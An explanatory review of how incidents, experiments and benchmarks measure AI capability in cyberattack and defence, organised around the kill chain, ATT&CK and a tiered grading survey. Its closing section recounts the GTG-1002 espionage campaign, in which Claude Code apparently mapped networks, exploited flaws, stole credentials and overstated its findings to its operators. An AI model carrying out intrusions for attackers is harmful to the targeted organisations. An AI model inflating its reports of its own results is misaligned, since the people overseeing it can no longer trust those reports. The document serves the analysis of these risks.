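# Evidence on AI capabilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence: what incidents, experiments and benchmarks can show

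## What counts as evidence that AI can attack or defend computer systems?

Evidence on AI in cybersecurity consists of the incidents, experiments and test scores that researchers use to judge how well AI systems can break into computers or help protect them. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text and code and can write both. A model by itself only produces output for someone to read. It becomes part of an AI agent when developers connect it to ordinary software so that it can run commands, read the results and choose a next step. The more dramatic claims about AI attackers and defenders mostly concern agents.

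A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to the people who could fix it. Zero-days attract most of the attention, but *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, points out that real intruders often get in through flaws that are already public, with stolen passwords, or by phishing (sending deceptive messages). A model could therefore be useful to an attacker without finding any new flaws, and even finding many may change little for attackers who don't need them.

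### Four claims in one sentence

"AI can hack" may be a claim about capability, use, effect or consequences. A claim about capability is that a model can do some task, such as finding the flaw in a given program. A claim about use is that people use the model for that task. A claim about effect is that using the model changes what attackers or defenders achieve, compared with what they would have achieved without it. A claim about consequences is that somebody suffers or escapes harm as a result.

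Each of the four needs its own evidence, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next, probably because the four look like steps in a sequence. Attackers may ignore a capable model because an older tool is cheaper, or use a model that doesn't help them much. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. People wanted summaries of published vulnerabilities, help with scripts, more persuasive wording for email fraud, and ways to pick out the sensitive files in a large store of documents. These attempts are plenty of evidence of use, but counting them cannot show how many people got something that a search engine would not have given them.

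Uplift is the usual term for how much AI improves a person's performance compared with doing the same work without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets people mount attacks that were beyond their skill, from throughput uplift, where it lets them mount more attacks or mount them faster. Throughput uplift can matter a good deal even when the model's work is only adequate, for example if it writes thousands of passable fraud emails at almost no cost.

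It is even harder to show what harm AI has caused. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, cite a 135% rise in social engineering (attacks that work by deceiving people) after ChatGPT came into wide use in 2023, and a 260% rise in voice phishing between 2022 and 2023. AI may have caused these rises, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the same months. The survey also cites a case from the Hong Kong police that links AI to a loss much more directly. Fraudsters used an AI-generated likeness of a company's chief financial officer on a video call to steal $25 million. Even so, criminals impersonated executives long before they could fake a video, and some of that loss might have happened without AI.

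This last worry is about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what attackers could already do with existing tools. Guo and colleagues base their whole survey on this idea and count only threats that AI introduces or amplifies. Marginal risk is the right quantity for most decisions about AI, but measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Nobody observed that, so researchers always have to estimate or construct it.

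The same gaps exist in defence, where people notice them less. If an AI system finds a flaw in a widely used program and writes a correct fix, that establishes capability, and also use if the program's maker adopts the fix. But the fix protects nobody until the people who run the program install the new version. Hospitals take 471 days on average to do so, according to a figure that Guo and colleagues quote.

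### Three kinds of evidence

A real-world incident is an event, outside any test, in which someone used AI against systems whose owners had not agreed to it, or in which an AI system acted on such systems itself. Incidents bear most directly on use, and also on consequences when investigators can trace the damage. They are weak evidence of effect, because each incident happens only once, with nothing to compare it to.

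A controlled result is a finding from an experiment in which the researchers set the target, the starting conditions and the measure of success. Such experiments are well suited to testing claims about effect, because researchers can give one group the AI system, withhold it from another and compare the two. Many experiments, however, only give an agent a target and record how far it gets, which is evidence about capability only. The more ambitious experiments use a cyber range, a simulated network in which a whole attack or defence can take place across several machines.

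A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It provides direct evidence of capability and little else. Missotten and colleagues divide benchmarks into those that test knowledge, usually with multiple-choice questions, and those that require an agent to act on a system that responds to its actions. Many of the second kind consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". The format comes from human competitions and makes scoring easy, because the scorer only has to check the string. Unlike an office network, a CTF task is known to have a way in, because its designer planted a flaw on purpose. The designer has often left hints too, and the task usually involves only one machine.

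There is no sharp line between an experiment and a benchmark, because a range exercise becomes a benchmark once researchers freeze it and run one model after another through it. The distance between a result and the claim it is used to support matters more. In early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 unpublished challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, and it solved 11, including only one of the hardest dozen. This shows what the model could do with those puzzles under that set-up, but not how many more companies criminals would break into with its help. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same point about defence, where a high score on a puzzle about taking programs apart does not settle whether a company should spend money on making its programs harder to take apart.

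To relate results on puzzles to attacks on companies, researchers need a description of the parts of an attack, so they can see which part each result concerns. They have mostly borrowed two descriptions that security analysts wrote for another purpose.

### The cyber kill chain

The older of the two comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. In the 2000s its security team faced patient, well-funded intruders who came back month after month for defence secrets, a type of attacker that the trade calls an advanced persistent threat. The usual practice was to respond after a break-in and repair the flaw that had let the intruder in. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, thought this guaranteed that defenders would always be late, and proposed to treat an intrusion as a sequence of stages instead. They took the idea from American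 military doctrine, which describes the targeting of an enemy as a chain because a failure at any link interrupts the whole. Their chain has seven links:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches possible targets and selects some.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder combines an exploit with a remote-control program in something that can travel, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. In the cases that Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010 it mostly came by email attachment, website or USB stick.
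4. Exploitation: the intruder's code starts to run, through a flaw in the software or through a user who has fallen for a trick.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting foothold on the machine.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server outside, and from then on a person can steer it.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what he came for, whether that is copying files, altering them, shutting something down or moving on to other machines.

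The model was designed for defence. Its central argument was that an intruder has to get through all seven stages, so a defender needs to stop only one, and that intruders who want to save effort will reuse tools from one attempt to the next. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three emails that reached their company in March 2009. The first went to five people and posed as a message from a real employee of an aeronautics institute. The second came a day later from the same sender and advertised a conference on missile defence. The third arrived almost three weeks afterwards, from a new sender to new recipients, and promised pictures of celebrities without makeup. It exploited a zero-day, a flaw in PowerPoint that Microsoft acknowledged only ten days later and patched in May. Nobody could have blocked the exploit by recognising it, but the email had come through the same network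 address as the second one, and it would have installed the same program as the earlier emails, which would have called the same server. The analysts knew all this from the earlier attempts, and the attack failed.

The adversary here is a human team with a budget, working by hand. Its weakness is that new methods take time and money to develop, so it changes one stage of an attack and repeats the others. This may not hold when a machine can rewrite every stage with little effort, which is one reason to want evidence on each stage.

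In the Lockheed Martin scheme, "exploitation" is the moment when the code runs on the victim's machine, but in AI testing it usually means working out how to take advantage of a flaw. Guo and colleagues therefore classify that skill as weaponisation. A headline that a model is "good at exploitation" nearly always refers to this preparatory skill.

### ATT&CK

The other scheme is much more detailed. In 2010, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, began acting as intruders on a live part of its corporate network while colleagues tried to detect them. They assumed that the intruder was already inside. To make the exercise realistic and measure whether detection was improving, the two teams needed a common list of what real intruders do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how that list grew into a public catalogue.

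The catalogue lists tactics, which are an intruder's immediate goals, and under each tactic the techniques for achieving it. MITRE describes the tactic of "initial access" as "the adversary is trying to get into your network", and phishing is one technique for doing so. "Persistence" means keeping that access, and one technique is to have the computer run the intruder's program at set times. A single technique can serve more than one tactic. Unlike the stages of the kill chain, the tactics need not occur in a fixed order.

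Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK at a middle level of detail, between the kill chain and databases of individual exploits and malicious programs. The kill chain shows the overall course of an attack but is too coarse to connect a particular action with a particular defence. The databases hold thousands of items but little information about when anyone would use them. ATT&CK draws mainly on published reports of real intrusions, with some additions from security research. This keeps it close to what attackers do, but also makes it dependent on what victims and investigators publish, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

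ATT&CK also changes over time. Its first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that the April release split the long-standing tactic of defence evasion into hiding from defences and breaking them. By October, ATT&CK listed 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, with new entries for techniques that rely on AI and for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A claim that a set of tests covers a given share of ATT&CK therefore needs a version number.

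AI researchers often use both schemes together. Guo and colleagues use the seven stages as headings, sort ATT&CK's entries under them, and grade the evidence for each from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. They treat attacks on people, such as fraud using a faked voice, separately because these often succeed without anyone breaking into a computer.

### Five steps of defence

Defence has no single, equally established scheme. Guo and colleagues divide it into five steps, which follow the life of a weakness more than the course of an intrusion.

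Proactive testing means looking for weaknesses before an attacker does, either by searching software for flaws or by hiring people to attempt a break-in (penetration testing). Attack detection means noticing an intrusion or a malicious program, usually by searching records of machine and network activity. Triage and forensics means deciding which alarms and flaws matter and finding out what happened, including whether a flaw is exploitable, what caused it and what an unfamiliar program does. Someone then has to develop a fix, and someone, often in a different organisation, has to deploy it and check that it breaks nothing else.

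Several of these skills are also useful to attackers. A system that finds flaws for a software maker can find them for a thief. Showing that a flaw is exploitable helps an engineer set priorities, but it is also the first step towards an exploit. The same experimental result can therefore be evidence about both attack and defence. To do harm, an attacker then needs one working way in, while making people safer requires a correct fix on every machine that matters. That fix is often needed quickly. Missotten and colleagues cite research on about 75,000 published vulnerabilities, which found that where a public exploit exists, it typically appears within two days.

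### An invented intrusion

Fennick, a made-up company, builds hospital beds and employs 300 people. A criminal group wants to obtain Fennick's unpublished designs and demand money for them.

The group starts with reconnaissance. It learns from the company's website and a few public profiles that a man called Owen pays the suppliers' invoices. Proactive testing could help at this stage, with testers working for Fennick making the same search first and reporting how much a stranger can find out. Next, in the weaponisation stage, the group builds a document that looks like an invoice, exploits a flaw in a common office program and contains the group's own remote-control program. It does this on its own computers, where Fennick can't see it. The maker of the office program might have prevented this if its own proactive testing had found the flaw early enough to develop a fix.

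For delivery, the attacker emails Owen an invoice from an address that is slightly different from the supplier's. Attack detection can stop the attack at this point if a mail filter catches the email or Owen notices the wrong address. Neither happens, and Owen opens the invoice. Whether exploitation succeeds now depends on deployment of the fix. The document would be harmless if the fix had come out in spring and Fennick had installed it, but Fennick had put off the update until after the holidays, so the code runs.

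Next, in the installation stage, the remote-control program sets itself to restart whenever Owen's computer does. In the command-and-control stage, it contacts the group's server. Attack detection could catch the program at either stage, and at the second it raises an alarm about odd traffic late at night. The alarm is one of several hundred that week. Triage determines whether and when an analyst looks at it, and forensics would help her trace the traffic back to Owen's invoice.

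Meanwhile the group has reached the "actions on objectives" stage. It moves from Owen's machine to the server with the designs and copies them. This can be the slow part of a real intrusion. Missotten and colleagues quote a 2016 estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving through the network once inside, and a 2024 median of 11 days before anyone noticed them. Detection can therefore still limit the loss. After that, Fennick can only use forensics to establish what was taken and install the neglected fix on every other machine.

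Suppose the police later seize the group's computers and find that a language model wrote the email to Owen. This is good evidence of use. It doesn't establish the model's effect, because a single intrusion provides no comparison with what Owen would have done if the criminals had written the invoice themselves. An experiment could provide one by sending both kinds of message to many employees at firms that had agreed to take part, and counting how many people open each kind. Even if the model's messages did far better, Fennick's loss would also have depended on a postponed update and an alarm that no one read.

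## How is the evidence graded for each stage?

Guo and colleagues searched research papers and public reports for cases in which AI had played a part in each stage of the kill chain and each step of defence, then gave each stage or step one of four grades. They first posted the survey in April 2025 and have revised it several times. The grades below come from the second version, which gives one for every row of its summary table. The third version, from October 2025, arranges the evidence differently and adds a survey of experts. Its source lists help explain a few grades that look odd in the second version.

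### The four tiers

The grade depends on where the search found something:

1. No demonstrated effect: the search found no impact of AI on this step.
2. Shown in research: it found research papers, but no reports from the real world.
3. Shown in the real world: it found research papers and also a few early demonstrations in the real world.
4. In large-scale real-world use: AI is already in wide use for this step.

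This scale measures how far AI has spread into practice, not how well it performs there. In terms of the four claims that "AI can hack" may contain, the second tier is about capability, and the third and fourth are about use. No tier requires a comparison of attacks with and without AI, although Guo and colleagues set out to assess marginal risk.

They put no number on "a few" demonstrations or on wide use, so the boundary between the third and fourth tiers is a matter of judgement. For example, they knew that companies were already using language models for penetration testing but had no statistics on how many, so they left the proactive testing step in the third tier. A practice with usage statistics can therefore get a higher grade than an equally common one without them.

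Victims of attacks usually disclose what they lost but rarely how the intruder did it, so a report may show that criminals used AI without showing what they used it for. Guo and colleagues therefore "include only reports with clear specifications for individual attack steps". Suppose a newspaper reported that a gang with AI tools had stolen the designs of Fennick, the invented maker of hospital beds. Under this rule, the story would count only towards actions on objectives, because it describes only the outcome. If the police then found that a model had written the email to Owen, the case would also count towards delivery.

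The rule keeps guesswork out of the early stages, but it concentrates the evidence in the last one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that AI looks widespread in the final goals of attacks and scarce in the stages before them, and they attribute the difference to what reports disclose. A low grade for an early stage may only mean that nobody published the details.

### The grades

In the second version, delivery, exploitation and installation share a grade, and so do the last two steps of defence.

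| Step | Grade | Main evidence | State of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: reconnaissance | Shown in the real world | Research on scanning and on gathering information about victims; a Microsoft report on hacking groups | Mostly written questions; one practical test with few methods |
| Attack: weaponisation | Shown in the real world | Research on malware and exploits; real cases mostly of simple attacks | Best coverage of any attack step, mainly through CTF tasks |
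| Attack: delivery, exploitation, installation | Shown in the real world | Reports of intruders getting in and installing programs; only research on keeping access | Very limited; none for keeping access |
| Attack: command and control | Shown in the real world | Reports of credential theft; only research on the rest | Very limited |
| Attack: actions on objectives | In large-scale real-world use | Reports of theft, fraud and disruption across web, mobile and cloud systems | Very limited |
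| Defence: proactive testing | Shown in the real world | Research on penetration testing; a flaw that Google found in live software | Many for finding flaws, with unreliable labels; few for penetration testing |
| Defence: attack detection | Shown in the real world | Working systems against malware and network intrusion | Many, with poor data |
| Defence: triage and forensics | Shown in research | Research on reproducing flaws, tracing their causes and taking programs apart | Few for reproducing flaws; none for tracing causes |
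| Defence: developing a fix | No demonstrated effect (joint grade) | Research on writing fixes; one fix for a real flaw | Few, and about ordinary bugs |
| Defence: deploying a fix | No demonstrated effect (joint grade) | None | None |

Attacks on people have a separate entry, also in the top tier. Guo and colleagues concluded from all this that AI had so far influenced attack more than defence.

Most of the steps are in the third tier, but the evidence for that grade varies a good deal. For reconnaissance, it comes largely from a single Microsoft report on how a Russian hacking group it calls Forest Blizzard and a Chinese one it calls Salmon Typhoon had used language models. Forest Blizzard wanted to understand what satellites can do. Guo and colleagues count this as "active scanning", which normally means probing a victim's network, but the group seems to have been reading about satellites.

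Command and control received the grade of its best-documented part. Guo and colleagues include in this step gaining higher privileges on a machine, keeping a hidden channel to it open, and obtaining credentials such as passwords, but they found real-world reports only for credentials. The third version cites three sources for that claim, one of which is a web page about a test of how fast AI can crack passwords, not a report of a break-in. Delivery, exploitation and installation share a grade, which was also set by their best-documented parts. There were reports of intruders using AI to get in and to install programs, but only research on using it for persistence.

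### The separate review of benchmarks

Benchmark scores do not affect the grades. Guo and colleagues reviewed benchmarks separately, and for attacks they recorded how much of each step the tests covered, what counted as success, and whether anyone kept the tasks up to date. Updating matters because old tasks and their solutions may be in a model's training data.

The most informative scoring method is to run the model's output and observe what happens. Many benchmarks instead used written questions, with a second language model marking the answers. This tests whether a model can describe an attack, but gives little evidence about whether it can carry one out. The RedCode benchmark scored malicious programs using VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. These products are good at recognising malware that has been seen before, so their results are an uncertain guide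 to whether a new program works.

Guo and colleagues judged attack benchmarks to be good only for the exploitation of vulnerabilities. For the other stages, they found shortcomings in what the benchmarks covered, how they scored it or how often they were updated. For reconnaissance they found one practical test, AutoPenBench, in which agents discovered possible targets on a remote network but could not identify which services on those machines were vulnerable, partly because the standard scanning tools gave them too little information. For persistence they found no benchmark, and so no scoring method.

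One benchmark, SecCodePLT, tried to follow an attack from beginning to end in a network where the designers had fixed the path and the target in advance. Guo and colleagues calculated a 0.2% success rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by multiplying its success rates on five separate steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero, but it had refused most of the requests, so its score mainly reflects those refusals rather than its ability. An attacker who could persuade it to comply might have got a different result.

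Even exploitation had weaker coverage than the table suggests. No benchmark in the second version was dedicated to writing exploits, so Guo and colleagues relied on CTF tasks and on tests that developers run before releasing a model. They concluded that the best models of the time could match an apprentice and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could handle some practitioner-level problems, but that expert-level problems remained mostly out of reach. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that many existing benchmarks counted a crash as a successful exploit. They describe exploitation as a series of steps from running a single faulty line of code to taking full control of the target, and say the hard part is getting from triggering the flaw to controlling anything. A test that stops at the crash can't show at which step a model gets stuck.

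Defence had more benchmarks, but they were concentrated in finding flaws and detecting attacks. PrimeVul tests whether a model can tell which pieces of code contain a vulnerability. The best models reached an F1 score of only about 30%, where F1 combines the share of real flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. These low scores may understate what models could do, because some of the labels were wrong and the models saw only a single function at a time. A function may be dangerous only when another part of the program calls it in a certain way. Scores in attack detection were very high, but they may overstate what models could do. Guo and colleagues had little trust in them because the data contained duplicates and accidental clues that gave away the answer.

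The other steps of defence had few tests. There was no test for tracing the cause of a flaw, and a good one would be difficult to build because even experts find it hard to establish the right answer. For reproducing flaws, Guo and colleagues cite a 75% success rate for GPT-4o on a benchmark called CRUXEval. They describe it as a test of triggering overflow bugs, but the scores in their appendix are for predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, which is a more general skill. For writing fixes, they used SWE-bench, where agents repair reported problems in Python projects. Most of those problems are unrelated to security. There was no benchmark for deploying fixes.

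Because the two reviews are separate, a step can do well in one and badly in the other. For example, writing security fixes received the lowest possible grade when models were already resolving about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

### Cases that strain the rules

A single incident can be enough for the third tier if the account of it is detailed. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the hacking campaign known as GTG-1002, in which a skilled team connected a model to software built for the purpose. The model helped the team do reconnaissance, develop exploits, handle data and plan how to move through networks. People chose the targets and made the key decisions. Since the account specifies the stages, it would count towards reconnaissance, weaponisation and actions on objectives, but not towards delivery or installation, which it doesn't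 mention. It would not raise any grade, because all three stages were already in the third tier or above. The grade also can't reflect that the operators had to check the model's output and sometimes found that it had invented vulnerabilities, although this seems important.

Statistics from security companies are harder to grade. Guo and colleagues cite a report by CrowdStrike, an American security company, of a 110% rise in attacks by intruders familiar with cloud systems, and a 75% rise in intrusions, "with AI enhancement". These figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI, or at which stage. The rule on individual steps, applied strictly, would exclude them, but Guo and colleagues use them as evidence for actions on objectives, the one stage in the top tier. CrowdStrike's report does contain a usable case, in which a criminal group called INDRIK SPIDER turned to ChatGPT while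 managing resources on Microsoft's cloud service. But one group asking for help with administration would support the third tier at most.

Flaws that laboratories find in live software cause the most confusion. Google's security researchers used an AI agent to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Nobody had used the flaw in an attack. Guo and colleagues correctly list Google's report under proactive testing. In the third version, they also list it among twelve sources for the claim that AI-enhanced attacks have caused real losses, and they count a news article about the same discovery as one of the few public reports of real-world exploitation. One finding by a defender has become evidence for three entries, two of them about attack. At least two more of the twelve sources are research papers, one of which introduces a benchmark. The top grade for actions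 on objectives may still be right, since the list also includes an OpenAI report on real misuse of its models, but fewer incidents support it than the number of sources suggests.

These misfilings all occur because the definition of the third tier doesn't specify whether "real world" means real software or a real attack. Researchers who find a flaw in a real program satisfy only the first meaning. That is probably good enough for a defensive step, because defenders look for flaws in real programs, but for an offensive step it shows only that the skill exists.

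Nobody has studied some steps, such as deploying fixes. Guo and colleagues found no work on deployment and gave it the lowest tier. They would have had to give the same grade if researchers had spent years trying to help hospitals install updates with AI and had failed every time. The third version marks the evidence on deployment as "NA", which is more accurate because it doesn't imply that anyone has looked for an effect.

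### Why fixing flaws got the lowest grade

The joint grade for developing and deploying fixes is harder to defend. The table row that gives the grade as "no demonstrated effect" also lists a fix for a real flaw in SQLite and research in which AI writes security fixes. Guo and colleagues cite ten works on writing fixes in their main text. Under their own definitions, this evidence puts developing fixes in at least the second tier.

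Whether it belongs in the third tier depends on the fix for a SQLite flaw, a different one from the flaw that Google found. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony from an industry body, an agent found and patched the flaw without human help in the summer of 2024, during a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. SQLite is a real program, but the agent fixed it in a competition. Guo and colleagues call the fix a real-world application, and they cite the same source in their section on weaponisation as an example of "real-world attacks". If a competition counts as real-world evidence there, it should also count towards the third tier here.

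They most likely combined the two steps and gave both the grade of the worse one, which was the lowest grade because there was no work on deployment. They did the opposite with attacks. Command and control received the grade of credential theft, its best-documented part, although the rest of that step existed only in research. The remediation row would be in the second or third tier under the method they used for attacks. Command and control and the joint row for delivery, exploitation and installation would both fall to the second tier under the method they used for remediation. Either method is defensible, but using one for attack and the other for defence makes defence look further behind than the evidence shows.

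Guo and colleagues stress that fixing flaws remains slow and labour-intensive, so by "no demonstrated effect" they may have meant that AI had not changed how organisations do it. That would be a reasonable claim about remediation in early 2025. But it is a stricter test than the one in their definitions, and reconnaissance might not pass it, since the evidence there is two hacking groups asking a chatbot questions. The third version removes most of the confusion by separating development from deployment and listing the SQLite fix beside development. In the second version, it is safest to read the row as a grade for deployment only.

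### What later results changed

A survey like this goes out of date quickly. Dawn Song, who co-wrote it, said in a talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), that her group had launched the Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory at Berkeley RDI, a research centre of the University of California. The observatory is an open platform where researchers can continuously monitor AI's abilities in cybersecurity. Regular monitoring would address outdated results, but would not by itself settle what counts as "real world" or how to grade two steps at once, which are questions about the grading rules.

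By autumn 2026 the judgements about benchmarks were more out of date than the grades. Two exploitation benchmarks, *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* (2026), appeared in May 2026, and *ExploitGym* reports that the leading models now perform strongly on many of the earlier tests. In CyberGym, one earlier test, agents have to reproduce known flaws in real software. TrendAI (2026), a security company, ranks its own system first with 97% and gives the August 2026 scores of two general models as 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. TrendAI has an interest in the ranking, though less obviously in its competitors' scores.

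Tests of the later stages of attack have also become more ambitious. *The Offensive Frontier*, by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, describes trials in which all but one of the models broke into a network unaided. Four took full control of it, and another four got as far as moving between machines. These are the company's claims about its own tests, and they concern capability, so they can't move a stage into the fourth tier. But they weaken the old conclusion that models could manage only the opening stages.

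Step by step, the position in autumn 2026 was roughly this:

- Reconnaissance: the third tier still holds, now with better support, because GTG-1002 is a real campaign with the stage specified.
- Weaponisation: the third tier holds, but the statement that no benchmark for writing exploits exists is out of date.
- Delivery, exploitation and installation: the third tier holds, while Booz Allen's trials have partly overtaken the view that tests barely reach this far.
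- Command and control: research evidence is much stronger if those trials are sound, though they don't add to the thin record of real use.
- Actions on objectives: the stage already had the top grade, and GTG-1002 adds the kind of detail that its original sources often lacked.
- Proactive testing: the third tier now looks cautious, as Song reports that models can find zero-days for a few dollars, but cheap discovery is not the same as wide use.
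- Attack detection: no clear reason to change the third tier, and newer models do nothing to repair the faulty data in the old benchmarks.
- Triage and forensics: the CyberGym scores have overtaken the old picture for reproducing flaws, but not for tracing their causes.
- Developing a fix: the lowest grade was doubtful from the start, and *ExploitGym* lists a benchmark for writing patches among earlier work, so the shortage of tests has eased as well.
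- Deploying a fix: the lowest grade stands for want of evidence, since the newer benchmarks concern finding, exploiting and repairing flaws and stop before anyone has to install the repair.

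## What can a real-world incident show?

In the survey by Guo and colleagues, a stage can reach the top two grades only if someone has reported AI in real use. The people who write such reports have usually seen only part of the attack, which limits what the reports can establish.

### Who sees which part of an attack

Suppose the criminals who broke into Fennick, the invented maker of hospital beds, had used a commercial language model. Its developer would have a record of their requests, perhaps for help wording an invoice reminder and fixing a program that kept crashing. But the developer can't see into Fennick's network, so it wouldn't know whether Owen opened the invoice. The incident responders, specialists Fennick calls in after the break-in, can examine the email, the malicious program and the network records, but an email looks much the same whether a criminal or a model wrote it.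 Fennick's managers decide how much of the responders' findings to publish, and may prefer not to disclose the postponed update.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect attacks by AI agents, describe the same division. Companies that run models and cloud services can observe an attack at its source, and network operators can observe it when it reaches them, but neither view is sufficient. Developers are also seeing less of an attack because attackers now split their work between models. In an attack on the Mexican government, they used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In another campaign, they used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder tasks. Each developer may then see only a few requests that look harmless alone, and no developer sees the requests sent to a downloaded model that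 attackers run on their own machines.

Malicious programs that contact a language model while they run are an exception, because investigators who recover one can tell that it uses AI, and at which stage of the attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented one called LAMEHUG, which Russian state hackers had deployed and which obtained its commands from a model. A model that only helped to prepare an attack may leave no trace on the victim's systems.

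Guo and colleagues noticed that most reports give only the final impact. This is probably partly because victims know best what they lost but are the least likely to have seen the attacker's prompts to the AI system.

### Why counts of incidents give no rate

Calculating a rate from a count of incidents requires a total to divide by, such as the number of attacks or of companies at risk, and nobody has that total for AI-assisted attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures and misuse of AI agents, acknowledges that its counts mainly reflect who publishes. A single research site supplies the largest block of records, and companies that disclose their problems properly look worse than those that don't. People seldom report cases in which safeguards worked. The registry also counts a whole malware campaign as one record, the same as an incident with a single victim.

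AI developers can count cases on a larger scale. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites data that Anthropic provided for Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic confirmed 793 "threat actors" who had broken its rules. The median actor wanted help with about 15 ATT&CK techniques, and the most ambitious with 40 to 50. This is far more detail about the stages of an attack than victims normally provide. But the data only cover people Anthropic caught on its own service, so a rise in the total could mean that more criminals are using Claude or that Anthropic has become better at finding them. As with the 12,000 attempts that Google collected, the requests also don't show whether the help was any good.

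The same paper tried to classify how exposed large financial companies are to AI-enabled attacks. It found no source that separated breaches by how much AI had contributed, and declined to give even a best guess. Trends in incident reports are also hard to attribute to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a change may come from AI assistance or from something unrelated.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a shared dataset that records the same details about each past operation, including the attackers' capabilities, the target's defences and the outcome. This would make cases much easier to compare, though the dataset would still contain only operations that someone had discovered and described.

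### Four questions for any report

Given these gaps, it helps to put the same four questions to every report of an AI-assisted attack:

1. Did the attackers use AI?
2. At which stages did they use it?
3. Did the AI succeed at those stages?
4. Would the attack have worked without it?

Good evidence that attackers used AI includes an AI developer's logs, a captured program that calls a model, and the attackers' own computers. Speed and polished language are weaker evidence, since ordinary automation is also fast and some criminals write well. Identifying which stages of an attack involved AI requires a record of the tasks that the attackers gave the model. Establishing that the attack succeeded generally requires records from both the attacker and the victim, because a model's output may describe a break-in that didn't happen.

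Investigators can't be sure from a single incident whether the attack would have worked without AI, but they can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether older tools already did the same job, how long similar attacks used to take, and whether this group had managed them before. A headline about an "AI-powered attack" usually shows only that the attackers used AI.

### GTG-1002

The campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is a good first case because the company published so much about it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in September 2025. The evidence that the group used Claude Code is strong because the activity took place on Anthropic's own service. Outsiders have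 less evidence about who the attackers were. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them, but has not published all its evidence for this.

Anthropic's report also describes what Claude did at each stage. After people chose the targets, Claude mapped their networks, looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. A person had to approve the move from preparation to attack. Claude then used the exploits to get in, collected credentials, moved between systems and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example it also set up a hidden user account for later access. Irregular's shorter account left out delivery and installation, but Anthropic's report covers both, so the campaign is evidence for those stages too.

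Most of the publicity concerned Anthropic's claim that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The full report gives this figure as a share of the "tactical" work, and Anthropic estimated it from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. Anthropic's announcement gives it as a share of "the campaign", and Mittelsteadt and colleagues repeat it as a share of the operation. But the tactical work doesn't include building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it.

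Even for the tactical work, a percentage is an odd measure of autonomy. In one sequence Claude worked for between one and four hours, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. By time, Claude did nearly everything. But Anthropic also estimates that each intrusion had four to six critical decision points at which people stepped in, and the percentage doesn't show how badly things would have gone if nobody had. (The announcement also claimed at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.)

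Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as a victim. Anthropic doesn't explain where the other attempts failed, or how many tries each stage took. It reports that Claude often overstated its findings, offered credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anyone who reconstructed the campaign from Claude's progress notes would therefore overestimate how well it went. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations but published nothing from them.

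The harshest criticism concerned what outsiders could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. That reasonably answers the worry that defenders got nothing useful, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, written for American legislators, notes that some researchers doubt both the campaign's success and its autonomy.

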